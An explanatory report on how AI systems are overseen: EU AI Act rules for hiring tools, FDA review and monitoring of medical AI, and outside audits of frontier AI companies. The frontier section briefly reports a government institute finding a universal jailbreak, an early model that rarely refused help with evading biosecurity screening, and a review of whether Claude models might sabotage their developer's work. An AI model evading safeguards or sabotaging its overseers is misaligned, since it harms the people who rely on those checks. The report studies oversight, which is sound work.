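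They also found that the high-risk rules don't cover AI that controls safety in most custom-made medical devices. AI in a product counts as high-risk only if the product's own safety law requires an outside assessment. Most custom-made medical devices don't need one, even in risk classes where mass-produced devices do.

### When a change requires a new assessment

A vendor must repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the vendor did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the vendor described in advance don't count as substantial modifications.

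If the vendor of the CV program replaces the language model inside it, that is a substantial modification if the original file didn't cover the replacement and the new model scores women's CVs differently. But the vendor compares the two models' scores itself, and a vendor that looks less carefully will find fewer reasons to reassess. Vendors with a certificate from a notified body have less freedom, because they must report any change that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides what happens next.

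Employers have less information. They may not know that the model has changed, and the Act doesn't require them to run their own tests after an update.

### What Article 14 asks of the overseer

No outsider routinely examines a hiring tool, so the person overseeing it matters a great deal. The Commission's text of *Article 14* requires vendors to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, spot anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely.

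Article 14 also requires vendors to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, or trusting the machine too readily. It is the only cognitive bias the Act mentions. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this duty is misplaced because employers control some of the causes, such as time pressure and heavy workloads. A vendor could comply by putting a warning in the manual, but a recruiter with 400 CVs to review by Friday may remember the warning and still follow the ranking.

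Article 14 does not require the overseer to look at every decision. A recruiter who reads only the top 50 of 1,000 candidates ranked by a program can remove someone it ranked too high, but will not see a good candidate it ranked 700th. At three minutes each, reading the other 950 CVs would take nearly 48 hours, and the employer probably bought the program to save that time.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it.

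How much the second person adds depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. In a hypothetical example, 5% of false matches look so similar that they fool everybody, and each checker wrongly confirms 5% of the rest. One checker would then confirm 9.75% of false matches, and two would confirm 5.2%. If each checker still confirmed 9.75% but their mistakes were unrelated, two would confirm just under 1%. EU or national law can also waive the rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match may do the most harm.

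### Do overseers correct the machine?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. It concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. The requirement can also do harm, because it makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and lets an agency adopt it without dealing with its faults. Green would instead require an agency to show evidence that its form of oversight works, and to get democratic approval, before using the algorithm.

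Green's review was about government and appeared before the Act became law. Two experiments from 2025 are more similar to the case of the CV program. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They made decisions with advice from either an ordinary AI that discriminated or one programmed to be fair. The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory advice as the fair advice, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

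In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose between job candidates of different races, either alone or with recommendations from a simulated AI. People who worked alone or with an unbiased AI chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, people chose candidates of that race up to 90% of the time. Some were swayed even though they thought the AI's recommendations were poor.

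Both experiments used simulated decisions. Professionals might take more care when real jobs are at stake, or less because they have deadlines to meet. Both experiments also tested only one kind of fault, bias, which is probably the hardest kind for an individual to see because it appears only across many decisions. A recruiter would notice a more obvious fault, such as the program ranking an experienced nurse last for a nursing job.

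The impact ratios from New York's audits are better suited to that job. European employers now have more freedom to calculate something similar. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which also postponed the high-risk rules, lets them process sensitive data such as ethnicity where strictly necessary to detect bias, but it states that this does not oblige them to look for bias.

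### Training, authority and better screens

Defenders of human oversight reply that such results come from oversight done badly. Article 26 of the Act requires employers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and Article 14 requires vendors to supply suitable interface tools. AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, has published a guideline on Article 14.

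The evidence for training is mixed. Wilson and colleagues found that people who took a test of their unconscious associations before screening CVs were 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes about the job. But in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's answers critically. Doctors who received advice with deliberate errors in half of the cases scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those given error-free advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped, but the training didn't stop the wrong advice from lowering doctors' scores.

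The evidence for interface design is stronger. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested screens that made people think before accepting an AI's advice, for example by asking for their own answer first. People followed wrong advice less often with these screens than with screens that showed the advice and an explanation. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a vendor that wants satisfied customers has a reason to leave those designs out.

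Authority may be the easiest of the three to fake. An employer can give a recruiter the right to overrule the program but also set a target for CVs processed per hour. The target discourages overruling, which takes time and needs a justification, while agreeing takes one click. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study needed guidance on when to overrule the AI, which suggests that the right to do so doesn't help much if staff don't know when their employer wants them to use it.

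The defenders are right that good design can improve oversight, but the Act gives companies little reason to find out whether their oversight works. Vendors must test the system's accuracy, but nobody has to measure how many of its errors the overseer catches. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective or when an overseer understands a system well enough. An authority could fall back on a checklist to confirm that the training took place and the stop button exists, which would be easy but would show little about whether the overseer would ever press the button.

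An employer could run a better test at little expense by slipping 50 CVs with deliberately wrong scores into a recruiter's normal work and removing them before any hiring decision. If the recruiter corrected 30, the detection rate would be about 60%, give or take 14 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a recruiter who catches most errors from one who catches almost none. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the official standards under the Act should refer to current research on automation bias. Those standards would be a natural place to recommend such tests.

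### Why the high-risk rules start late

The late arrival of those standards was one of the main reasons for the delay. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for Annex III systems were due to start. It postponed those rules by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. Its preamble also cites late guidance and member states' slowness in setting up the authorities and assessment systems the Act needs. According to the preamble, enforcing the original date would have raised companies' costs too much.

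The Commission had proposed in November 2025 that the rules start six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other tools were ready. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) recounts that Parliament and the member states' governments both preferred fixed dates. Fixed dates let companies plan and keep slow committees from postponing the rules indefinitely, but the rules could start before the standards are ready.

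### Shortages of standards and assessors

The Act's requirements are broad. For example, a CV program must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the Act does not quantify. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. Once the Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following the standard complies with the requirements it covers. A company may comply in another way, but it must then demonstrate this itself.

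Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards. They missed their original deadline in 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the emergency measures they adopted that October to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. According to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*, the Commission pressed for the "long-overdue" standards at a committee meeting that November, when they were at varying stages.

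According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each published standard against the Act before companies that follow it are presumed to comply. If the standards arrive at the end of 2026, less than a year will remain for the Commission to review them and for vendors to adapt. The Commission's guidance on post-market monitoring isn't due until 2 September 2027, three months before vendors of hiring tools must comply.

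The people who write these standards will settle questions that affect the public, such as how much testing is enough. On 27 November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions, asked the Commission to make their work more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

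Notified bodies are also in short supply. They can't assess AI systems until a national authority has approved them to do so, and Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some member states were late to appoint even those authorities. Under the July regulation, organisations that already assess products such as medical devices can make a single application that also covers AI, where the product's own law provides for that. Under certain conditions, they may also assess AI in those products for 18 months without a separate approval. But that period ends in January 2028, about six months before the rules for AI in products start to apply. Notified bodies that haven't obtained full approval by then could be unavailable when demand is highest.

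The shortages of harmonised standards and notified bodies make each other worse. A vendor of face-recognition software can assess its own product only if it applies harmonised standards in full. Until those standards are ready or the Commission issues a substitute, every such vendor needs a notified body to assess its product. Finishing the standards, which almost everyone wants, will shorten the queue because many vendors will no longer need an outside assessor. It will also reduce outside scrutiny of face recognition.

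### Objections to the delay

In November 2025, before the Commission had published its proposal, 127 civil society organisations and trade unions criticised the wider package of changes to EU digital law as the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history. In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities supported some of the simplification but raised concerns about postponing the core rules for high-risk AI systems. They asked lawmakers to keep the delay as short as possible and to consider leaving some duties, such as those on transparency, on the original timetable.

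Others thought the delay did too little for business. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) says Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". Raposo considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and the changes mostly cosmetic.

The case for a 16-month delay is weaker for hiring tools than for biometrics. Vendors of hiring tools don't need a notified body, so the shortage of assessors doesn't affect them. The missing standards do affect them, but some duties hardly depend on a standard. An employer can tell applicants that it uses a ranking program, or name a recruiter with the power to overrule the program, before there is a standard for accuracy. Until December 2027, applicants have to rely on older data protection and discrimination laws.

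The postponement also enlarges a permanent exemption. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that systems on the market before the new date come under the high-risk rules only if their makers substantially modify them afterwards. Systems used by public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The July regulation applies the exemption to a whole type and model, so one lawful sale before the deadline exempts every later copy of the same design.

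A vendor that launches a CV program in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it for years without doing a conformity assessment. Many vendors will eventually lose the exemption because they will want to update their models. But vendors judge whether their own updates are significant, and a vendor whose old model treats women unfairly would have a legal reason to leave it unchanged.

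## Medical AI in the United States: review before sale and changes after it

American makers of medical AI also have a reason to leave an old model unchanged, because a significant change can mean another government review. Before selling a program that reads scans, a company usually has to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. FDA staff read the company's test results, ask questions and can reject the program. Independent experts therefore make the decision, which is not the case with New York's audits or the EU's self-assessments. But the FDA reviews one version of a program, and hospitals may use that program for years.

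### How a device reaches the market

The FDA sorts devices into three risk classes, which largely determine the route to market. Most AI devices are moderate-risk and take the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The De Novo route is for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no such predecessor. High-risk devices need premarket approval, for which the maker must supply clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective.

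FDA's list of authorised AI devices had grown to 1,614 by September 2026, according to *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). In June, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) put the number at about 1,450. FDA authorised 114 of these devices in 2020 and 335 in 2025. About three-quarters are for radiology, and none uses generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. FDA authorised 1,553 of the 1,614 devices (96%) through the 510(k) route, 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval.

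The 510(k) route doesn't require a maker to try its device on new patients. Many makers instead run the program on old scans with known diagnoses. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, looked for clinical performance studies of 903 devices. They found studies for 505 devices and none for 218, and the records for the other 180 didn't include this information.

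Evidence that a device helps patients is much rarer. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) could link only 34 devices to a registered trial that followed patients forward in time. Only three had studies that measured results such as deaths or hospital readmissions. Not every device needs such a trial. If a program only measures the size of a heart chamber, a test of its measurements may be enough.

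FDA's reviewers do find problems. In April 2026 the agency discussed one category of software that helps radiologists detect or diagnose disease. Over several years, it had put every submission in that category on hold before eventually clearing it. Each hold was partly due to deficiencies in the test methods or results. *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, by Carey, reports that many of the companies had already had a similar product cleared. FDA chose this example while defending its own role, and some of the deficiencies may have been small. Still, its specialists kept finding deficiencies in tests from experienced companies. New York's consumer agency had no such specialists when it checked employers' audits.

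### Why updates are awkward

The Congressional Research Service explains that FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same in use. This approach suits a device such as a hip implant. If the maker later changes a device, FDA generally requires a new 510(k) submission or, for a high-risk device, a supplement to the original approval.

AI developers expect to change their products often. FDA received the 510(k) for Annalise Enterprise, a program that helps radiologists decide which scans to read first, on 28 November 2025 and cleared it 95 days later, on 3 March 2026 (FDA, 2026). At that pace, a company that retrained its model every three months would finish each update before FDA cleared the previous one.

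Most makers therefore lock the model so that it doesn't learn from the scans it reads in hospitals. The version in use stays the same as the one the FDA reviewed, but the maker can't easily correct weaknesses that doctors discover.

### Approving the updates in advance

FDA proposed a way around this in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. In a predetermined change control plan, a maker sets out future updates and asks FDA to approve them along with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks for three things:

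1. The maker lists the changes it intends to make.
2. It explains how it will develop, test and release each change, including the results that a new version must achieve.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes.

FDA reviews the plan once, and the maker can then release any update that follows it without a new submission. The plan doesn't allow a device to keep learning by itself or take on new medical uses, and it doesn't allow a switch to any model the maker likes, as *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out.

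Suppose a company sells a program that looks for bleeding in brain scans and moves suspicious ones to the top of the radiologist's queue. The company developed it with scans from five hospitals and hopes to sell it to 40 more, some of which use other brands of scanner. Its plan allows only one kind of change, retraining the same model on scans from new hospitals.

The company must test each new version on 1,000 scans from patients whose data it hasn't used for training. Of these scans, 400 show bleeding, including 100 from a scanner called brand B. The plan sets three limits:

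| Test | Limit in the plan | Old version | First retrained version | Second retrained version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of bleeds found | At least 90% | 92% | 94% | 94% |
| Share of scans without bleeding correctly passed | At least 88% | 90% | 92% | 91% |
| Share of bleeds found on brand B scans | At most 3 points below the old version | 93% | 86% | 92% |

The first retrained version does better overall but misses 14 of the 100 bleeds on brand B scans, twice as many as before, so the company can't release it. The company adds more brand B scans to the training data and retrains the program. The second version passes, and the company installs it in every hospital and tells its customers what has changed. FDA doesn't review this version before its release. If the company later wants the program to find skull fractures too, it has to make a new submission.

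Real plans use similar tests. The maker of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, retrained it under a plan that FDA had authorised. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes the conditions. The new version had to meet the same accuracy targets as the original, on patients whose data the maker hadn't used for training. It also had to do no worse than the old version for particular groups of patients.

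The company still evaluates its own tests, but FDA has agreed to the passing threshold before the results are known. European vendors of hiring tools also set thresholds in advance, but no outsider has to agree to them.

A company could still get a bad version through by testing one version after another until one passes. Suppose each version that should fail has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the company tests ten such versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A careful plan would limit the number of attempts or require new scans for each one.

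### Few makers have a plan

FDA published final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and a new version in August 2025, but few companies use them. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, identified 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan.

The researchers also checked what the public could learn about each plan. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, gives the results:

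| Element of the plan | Share of plans that publicly reported it |
|---|---|
| List of changes | 90% |
| How the maker will develop and test them | 83% |
| How it will notify users | 74% |
| Assessment of benefits and risks | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

For more than a quarter of the plans, a hospital couldn't find all the elements that FDA recommends. Among plans that said how the maker would notify users, 33% used a message in the program itself and 70% relied at least partly on changes to the label or instructions, though a radiologist who has used a program for two years is unlikely to reread its instructions.

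The share is low partly because FDA authorised the first of these plans only in the third quarter of 2023. Dabek and colleagues call the low share a possible "missed opportunity" and say the barriers remain unidentified. One barrier may be that a plan covers only changes the maker can foresee. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, which discusses a European proposal to adopt such plans, notes that makers of innovative AI often can't predict what they will need to change.

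### What recalls reveal

A plan also does not help with a model that nobody updates. FDA depends on hearing about problems with such a model after sale, and recalls are the most visible sign of these problems. In the United States, a recall can be either a withdrawal or a correction, such as a software fix.

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices to FDA's recall records. Companies had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), some more than once, for 182 recalls in total. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general, which suggests that FDA's review missed faults that appeared soon after hospitals started using the devices. When the study ended,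 59% of the recalls were still unresolved, including 20 that were more than three years old.

Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation. Ren and colleagues, who studied 903 devices from the same FDA list, give reasons for caution. Companies recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one, but the gap shrank once the researchers allowed for other differences. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, with uncertainty ranges that overlapped almost completely.

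Hardware may explain some of that. Companies recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with a machine, compared with 2.1% of stand-alone programs. If the maker of an AI-equipped scanner recalls it for an electrical fault, the recall is not evidence of how well the AI works.

Ren and colleagues found that usage was the most common problem among recalled devices, affecting 12 of 43. This category includes doctors not using the software as the maker expected. A test on stored scans can't reveal this kind of fault, because no doctor is using the program to treat anyone.

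By another measure, AI devices look fairly safe. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covered devices that FDA cleared up to July 2023. It found reports of harm or malfunction for 5.2% of them and recalls for 5.8%, both lower than for 510(k) devices without AI, though these figures include only problems that someone noticed.

### Why FDA seldom hears about a decline

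Makers must report to FDA any deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and any malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined these reports for 823 AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Of the 943 reports, 594 concerned two products, a laboratory machine that identifies microbes and a home blood-glucose monitor. The researchers warn against concluding that these two are the worst devices, because their makers may report problems more diligently.

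The reports often lacked details an investigator would need. None gave the location of the event, 32% lacked its date, and 73% omitted whether the person reporting it was a health professional. Two reports recorded a death, but the text of both indicated that the device wasn't to blame.

The main problem is that an AI model can get worse without breaking, for example after a hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating older patients. More complete forms wouldn't solve this. Babic and colleagues argue that this kind of decline doesn't fit FDA's idea of a malfunction. *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI, says that makers don't have to report a gradual decline.

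Doctors would struggle to notice it too. Suppose a hospital runs the brain-scan program on 10,000 scans a year, 300 of which show bleeding. If the program finds 92% of bleeds, it misses 24 a year. If a new scanner reduces that to 85%, it misses 45. In a typical month, misses rise from two to about four, which could easily be chance, and several radiologists may share those four cases. Over a year, the increase is too large to be chance, but only someone who counts all the misses will see it.

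FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledges that makers evaluate many AI devices mainly with old data or fixed benchmarks, which "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". The agency asked hospitals and companies how they measure performance in use, what prompts them to investigate, and how they divide the work between human experts and automated monitoring. The comment period closed in December 2025.

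The document didn't change any rules. FDA had already urged makers in draft guidance to plan how they would monitor their devices, as Yoo and Bailey explain in *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*. But FDA guidance is not binding, whereas the EU's AI Act legally requires post-market monitoring of high-risk systems. Congress has told FDA to report on whether it needs new legal powers to oversee AI devices after deployment.

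### Should companies be able to sell first and monitor later?

If tests on old scans predict so little, FDA could spend less time on them and rely more on evidence from hospitals. In October 2025 Harrison.ai, the company behind Annalise Enterprise, petitioned for a similar change. Under its proposal, a company with an existing clearance for certain types of radiology AI could have launched further products of those types without a new 510(k). In return, it would have monitored them after sale, trained users and published more information.

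Harrison.ai argues for its proposal in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*. The United States could be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033, yet AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks there, which the company blames on regulation. Patients do lose out if a useful tool reaches them a year late. But the FDA has authorised more than 1,200 AI devices for radiology, so a lack of authorised products can't fully explain the low use. Harrison.ai would also have saved money under its own proposal.

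Most of the more than 45 comments on the petition opposed it. RSNA, a society of radiologists, objected that the exemption would have covered entirely new products as well as small improvements. FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026. The agency argued in its letter that clearance for one product doesn't prove a company can develop and test the next one properly. It also noted that companies would have written their own monitoring plans, and FDA would have had no mechanism to evaluate them.

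The petition claimed that radiologists would easily notice harmful changes in a program. FDA disagreed and gave the example of breast screening. When a program marks a suspicious area on a mammogram, the doctor often can't tell whether the program is right without a biopsy, so a healthy patient may undergo the procedure before the error is discovered.

FDA has relaxed its rules more readily elsewhere. In 2026 it updated its guidance on wellness products and on software that advises doctors, which the Congressional Research Service calls "somewhat deregulatory". Scott, Prebula and Kontos write in *AI as health care* that FDA is reducing oversight of tools whose analysis and recommendations a clinician can review independently. The clinician then does part of the checking that FDA would otherwise do.

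That is reasonable for a program that recommends a dose and shows the guideline it used, because the doctor can look up the guideline. It is riskier when checking the advice takes longer than the appointment. Training may not solve this, since wrong advice also misled doctors trained in AI in the Pakistani trial.

Generative AI could bring a larger change. In August 2026 FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use it. According to MedTech Dive, the agency is considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about such devices in exchange for more monitoring after sale. Makers would first test a device on benchmarks, then test the finished version in a clinical setting. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says explicitly that the paper proposes no change of policy, and it leaves open whether FDA has the legal authority for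 these ideas. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that FDA has also listed AI among its priorities for new guidance in fiscal year 2027.

Lighter review before sale in exchange for monitoring afterward makes sense only if the monitoring works, and FDA would probably not learn now that a device was slowly getting worse. Until that changes, lighter review is easier to justify for an update to a device that FDA has already examined than for a new product. Change control plans already allow lighter review for updates, with tests that FDA has approved.

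Better monitoring would take a lot of work. The hospital in the brain-scan example could have software compare the program's answers with its radiologists' reports every night. But if the radiologists see the program's answers before writing their reports and tend to accept them, the comparison will make the program look better than it is. An independent second reading of all 10,000 scans, at three minutes each, would take 500 hours a year. Reading a random sample would take less time but find fewer of the missed bleeds.

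Coleman (2025), in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, would limit the burden by concentrating on devices that are both unpredictable and capable of serious harm. But somebody has to identify these devices in advance, and a device that seemed predictable in tests may behave differently in a hospital with different scanners.

Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the maker supplies data confirming that its device works. A company would then have a commercial reason to pay for the 500 hours. FDA would have to be willing to let a clearance lapse, even if hospitals had come to depend on the device.

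## Frontier AI companies: outside audits and who can carry them out

The most capable AI models get less outside review before release than software that reads brain scans, although people use them for far more purposes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a general-purpose system as "frontier" if it is no more than a year behind the best. The companies that build these systems test each model themselves and publish the results. Many also let a few outside groups try a new model for days or weeks before release.

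### The company's own report

A company's safety report, or "system card", can cover many subjects. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on training data, safeguards and the company's internal use of the model. It also describes tests of whether the model could help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or the improvement of AI itself. OpenAI published the card on 17 November, the day it released the model.

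An AI company picks the tests for its own models, runs them and can revise the figures later. OpenAI revised figures within hours of announcing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Early copies of the launch post put the model's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, at 4.2%. By 5:20 that afternoon the figure was 2%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). The post's figure for the previous model had also dropped, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of how the available model performs. That may well be true, but readers of the post couldn't tell which figure was more accurate, and they could see the change only because an internet archive had saved the earlier copies.

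California and New York have made some of this reporting a legal duty. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and state how far outside evaluators took part. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. Violations can cost up to $1 million each. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, creates similar duties and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident.

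Neither law requires an outside audit. They also don't set a maximum level of risk for a model, so a company can write a lenient framework and comply with it. Brundage and colleagues add that both laws leave out social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further by requiring signatories to get independent evaluations if they can find qualified assessors. Signing is voluntary, and Meta had not signed by January 2026.

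### Three weeks with a new model

SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings four days later and a final report on 13 November, four days before the model's release. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI supplied several versions, including one without any biological safeguards.

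OpenAI's model has two layers of protection. The model is meant to refuse dangerous requests, and separate classifiers, which are models that sort requests into acceptable and unacceptable, are meant to catch any it doesn't refuse. SecureBio tested an early version with the classifiers off and found that it rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused these requests throughout, so the fault probably wouldn't have reached the public, but SecureBio could find it only because OpenAI let it switch off the classifiers.

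The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had earlier tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 against cyberattacks. Its experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that would let users get around the safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute couldn't properly test the final version. Anyone who wanted to know whether the fix worked therefore had to trust OpenAI.

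### What outsiders can't see

Most outside evaluators have the same access as an ordinary user. Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that even those given more access rarely, if ever, saw training data, the inside of the model or basic documentation of its training. Companies also limit how many queries a tester can send, and sometimes change the model during testing. Many companies won't promise not to train on the test questions, which would make the next model's answers to them worthless as evidence. Testers work under confidential contracts, and some system cards don't name them.

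A company also runs many more models than it sells. It may have research models, special versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An evaluator could correctly find that the public chatbot is safe but wrongly conclude the same about the company as a whole. This is one kind of what Brundage and colleagues call an "abstraction error".

An audit can mislead if the evaluator tests a model and assumes that the result still holds after the company changes the filters or connects the model to new tools. It can also mislead if the evaluator tests parts separately when the danger lies in the combination. For example, a chatbot that refuses to write a complete attack program might write ten harmless-looking pieces for an agent that assembles them. Poor security is another problem, because thieves who copy the model from a badly protected research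 server can run it without any of the safeguards that the evaluator tested.

### Auditing the whole company

Brundage and colleagues therefore want independent auditors to examine the company as well as its models. Auditors would verify the company's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. They would look at deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or tampering, and social harms. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that do this kind of assessment, so they stand to gain from more of it.

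The auditors would need to test the models and safeguards, trace how the company uses its computing hardware, and find out who makes decisions about safety. Hardware use matters because training a large model takes an enormous amount of computing. If a company's records account for only 80% of its chips' working time, the missing 20% could be due to sloppy bookkeeping or to training a model the company didn't disclose.

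Companies have good reasons to guard this information, because a leaked model could be worth billions to a competitor and dangerous if misused. Auditors could work on the company's premises or on devices it monitors, under contracts that penalise leaks. Companies planning a merger already do something similar when they let a small "clean team" read each other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK institute have also tried software that stops the tester from copying the model and the company from seeing the test, but so far only with small models that aren't in commercial use.

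### The four AI Assurance Levels

A three-week audit can't support the same conclusions as a three-year one. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers know how much an audit relies on the company's unverified claims.

| Level | Duration | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system, with safeguards on and off, and some internal documents | Undisclosed systems, practices that differ from the documents, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
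| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Parts of the inner workings of key systems, safety files, computing records, staff interviews | Faults in areas they didn't sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data, internal messages about safety, major decisions as they happen | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
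| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, tests of the hardware and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

A company might sell a well-protected chatbot while its engineers use a more powerful, undisclosed model with few safeguards. An AAL-1 auditor would test the chatbot, find no glaring problem and truthfully report that. AAL-2 auditors might hear of the second model in an interview or notice its computing time, but only if they happened to sample the right team or records. At AAL-3, auditors would have records of all major training runs and could go wherever they liked, so the company would have to falsify evidence to hide the model. AAL-4 audits are designed for companies that might do that, so several teams would check one another's work, examine the chips for tampering and offer rewards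 to whistleblowers.

The highest level resembles the inspections used to verify arms treaties, and its main purpose might be similar. If the United States and China agreed on limits for AI, neither would trust the other to comply without inspections.

The paper recommends AAL-1 for every frontier system and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. In January 2026 only AAL-1 was practical. The paper's contributors expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year and thought the two highest levels might be possible in 2027 if investment started at once. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Even for a company just above SB 53's revenue threshold, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of annual revenue. The company would probably object more to opening its records and making its staff available for months.

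Some work already comes close to the first level. METR, a non-profit evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's report on whether its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models might sabotage the company's work, and Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. METR examined the company's methods and evidence, and read an unredacted safety document so it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. SecureBio had similar access to GPT-6.2 Astra when it tested the model, but its test covered only biology and didn't examine how OpenAI makes decisions.

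### When a finding expires

An audit can become outdated within hours, because a company can change a filter in an afternoon. Brundage and colleagues propose matching the timing of each check to how quickly its subject changes. Auditors would examine matters that change slowly, such as who can stop a release, once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Software would continuously monitor the rest, including how the model responds and which safeguards are active.

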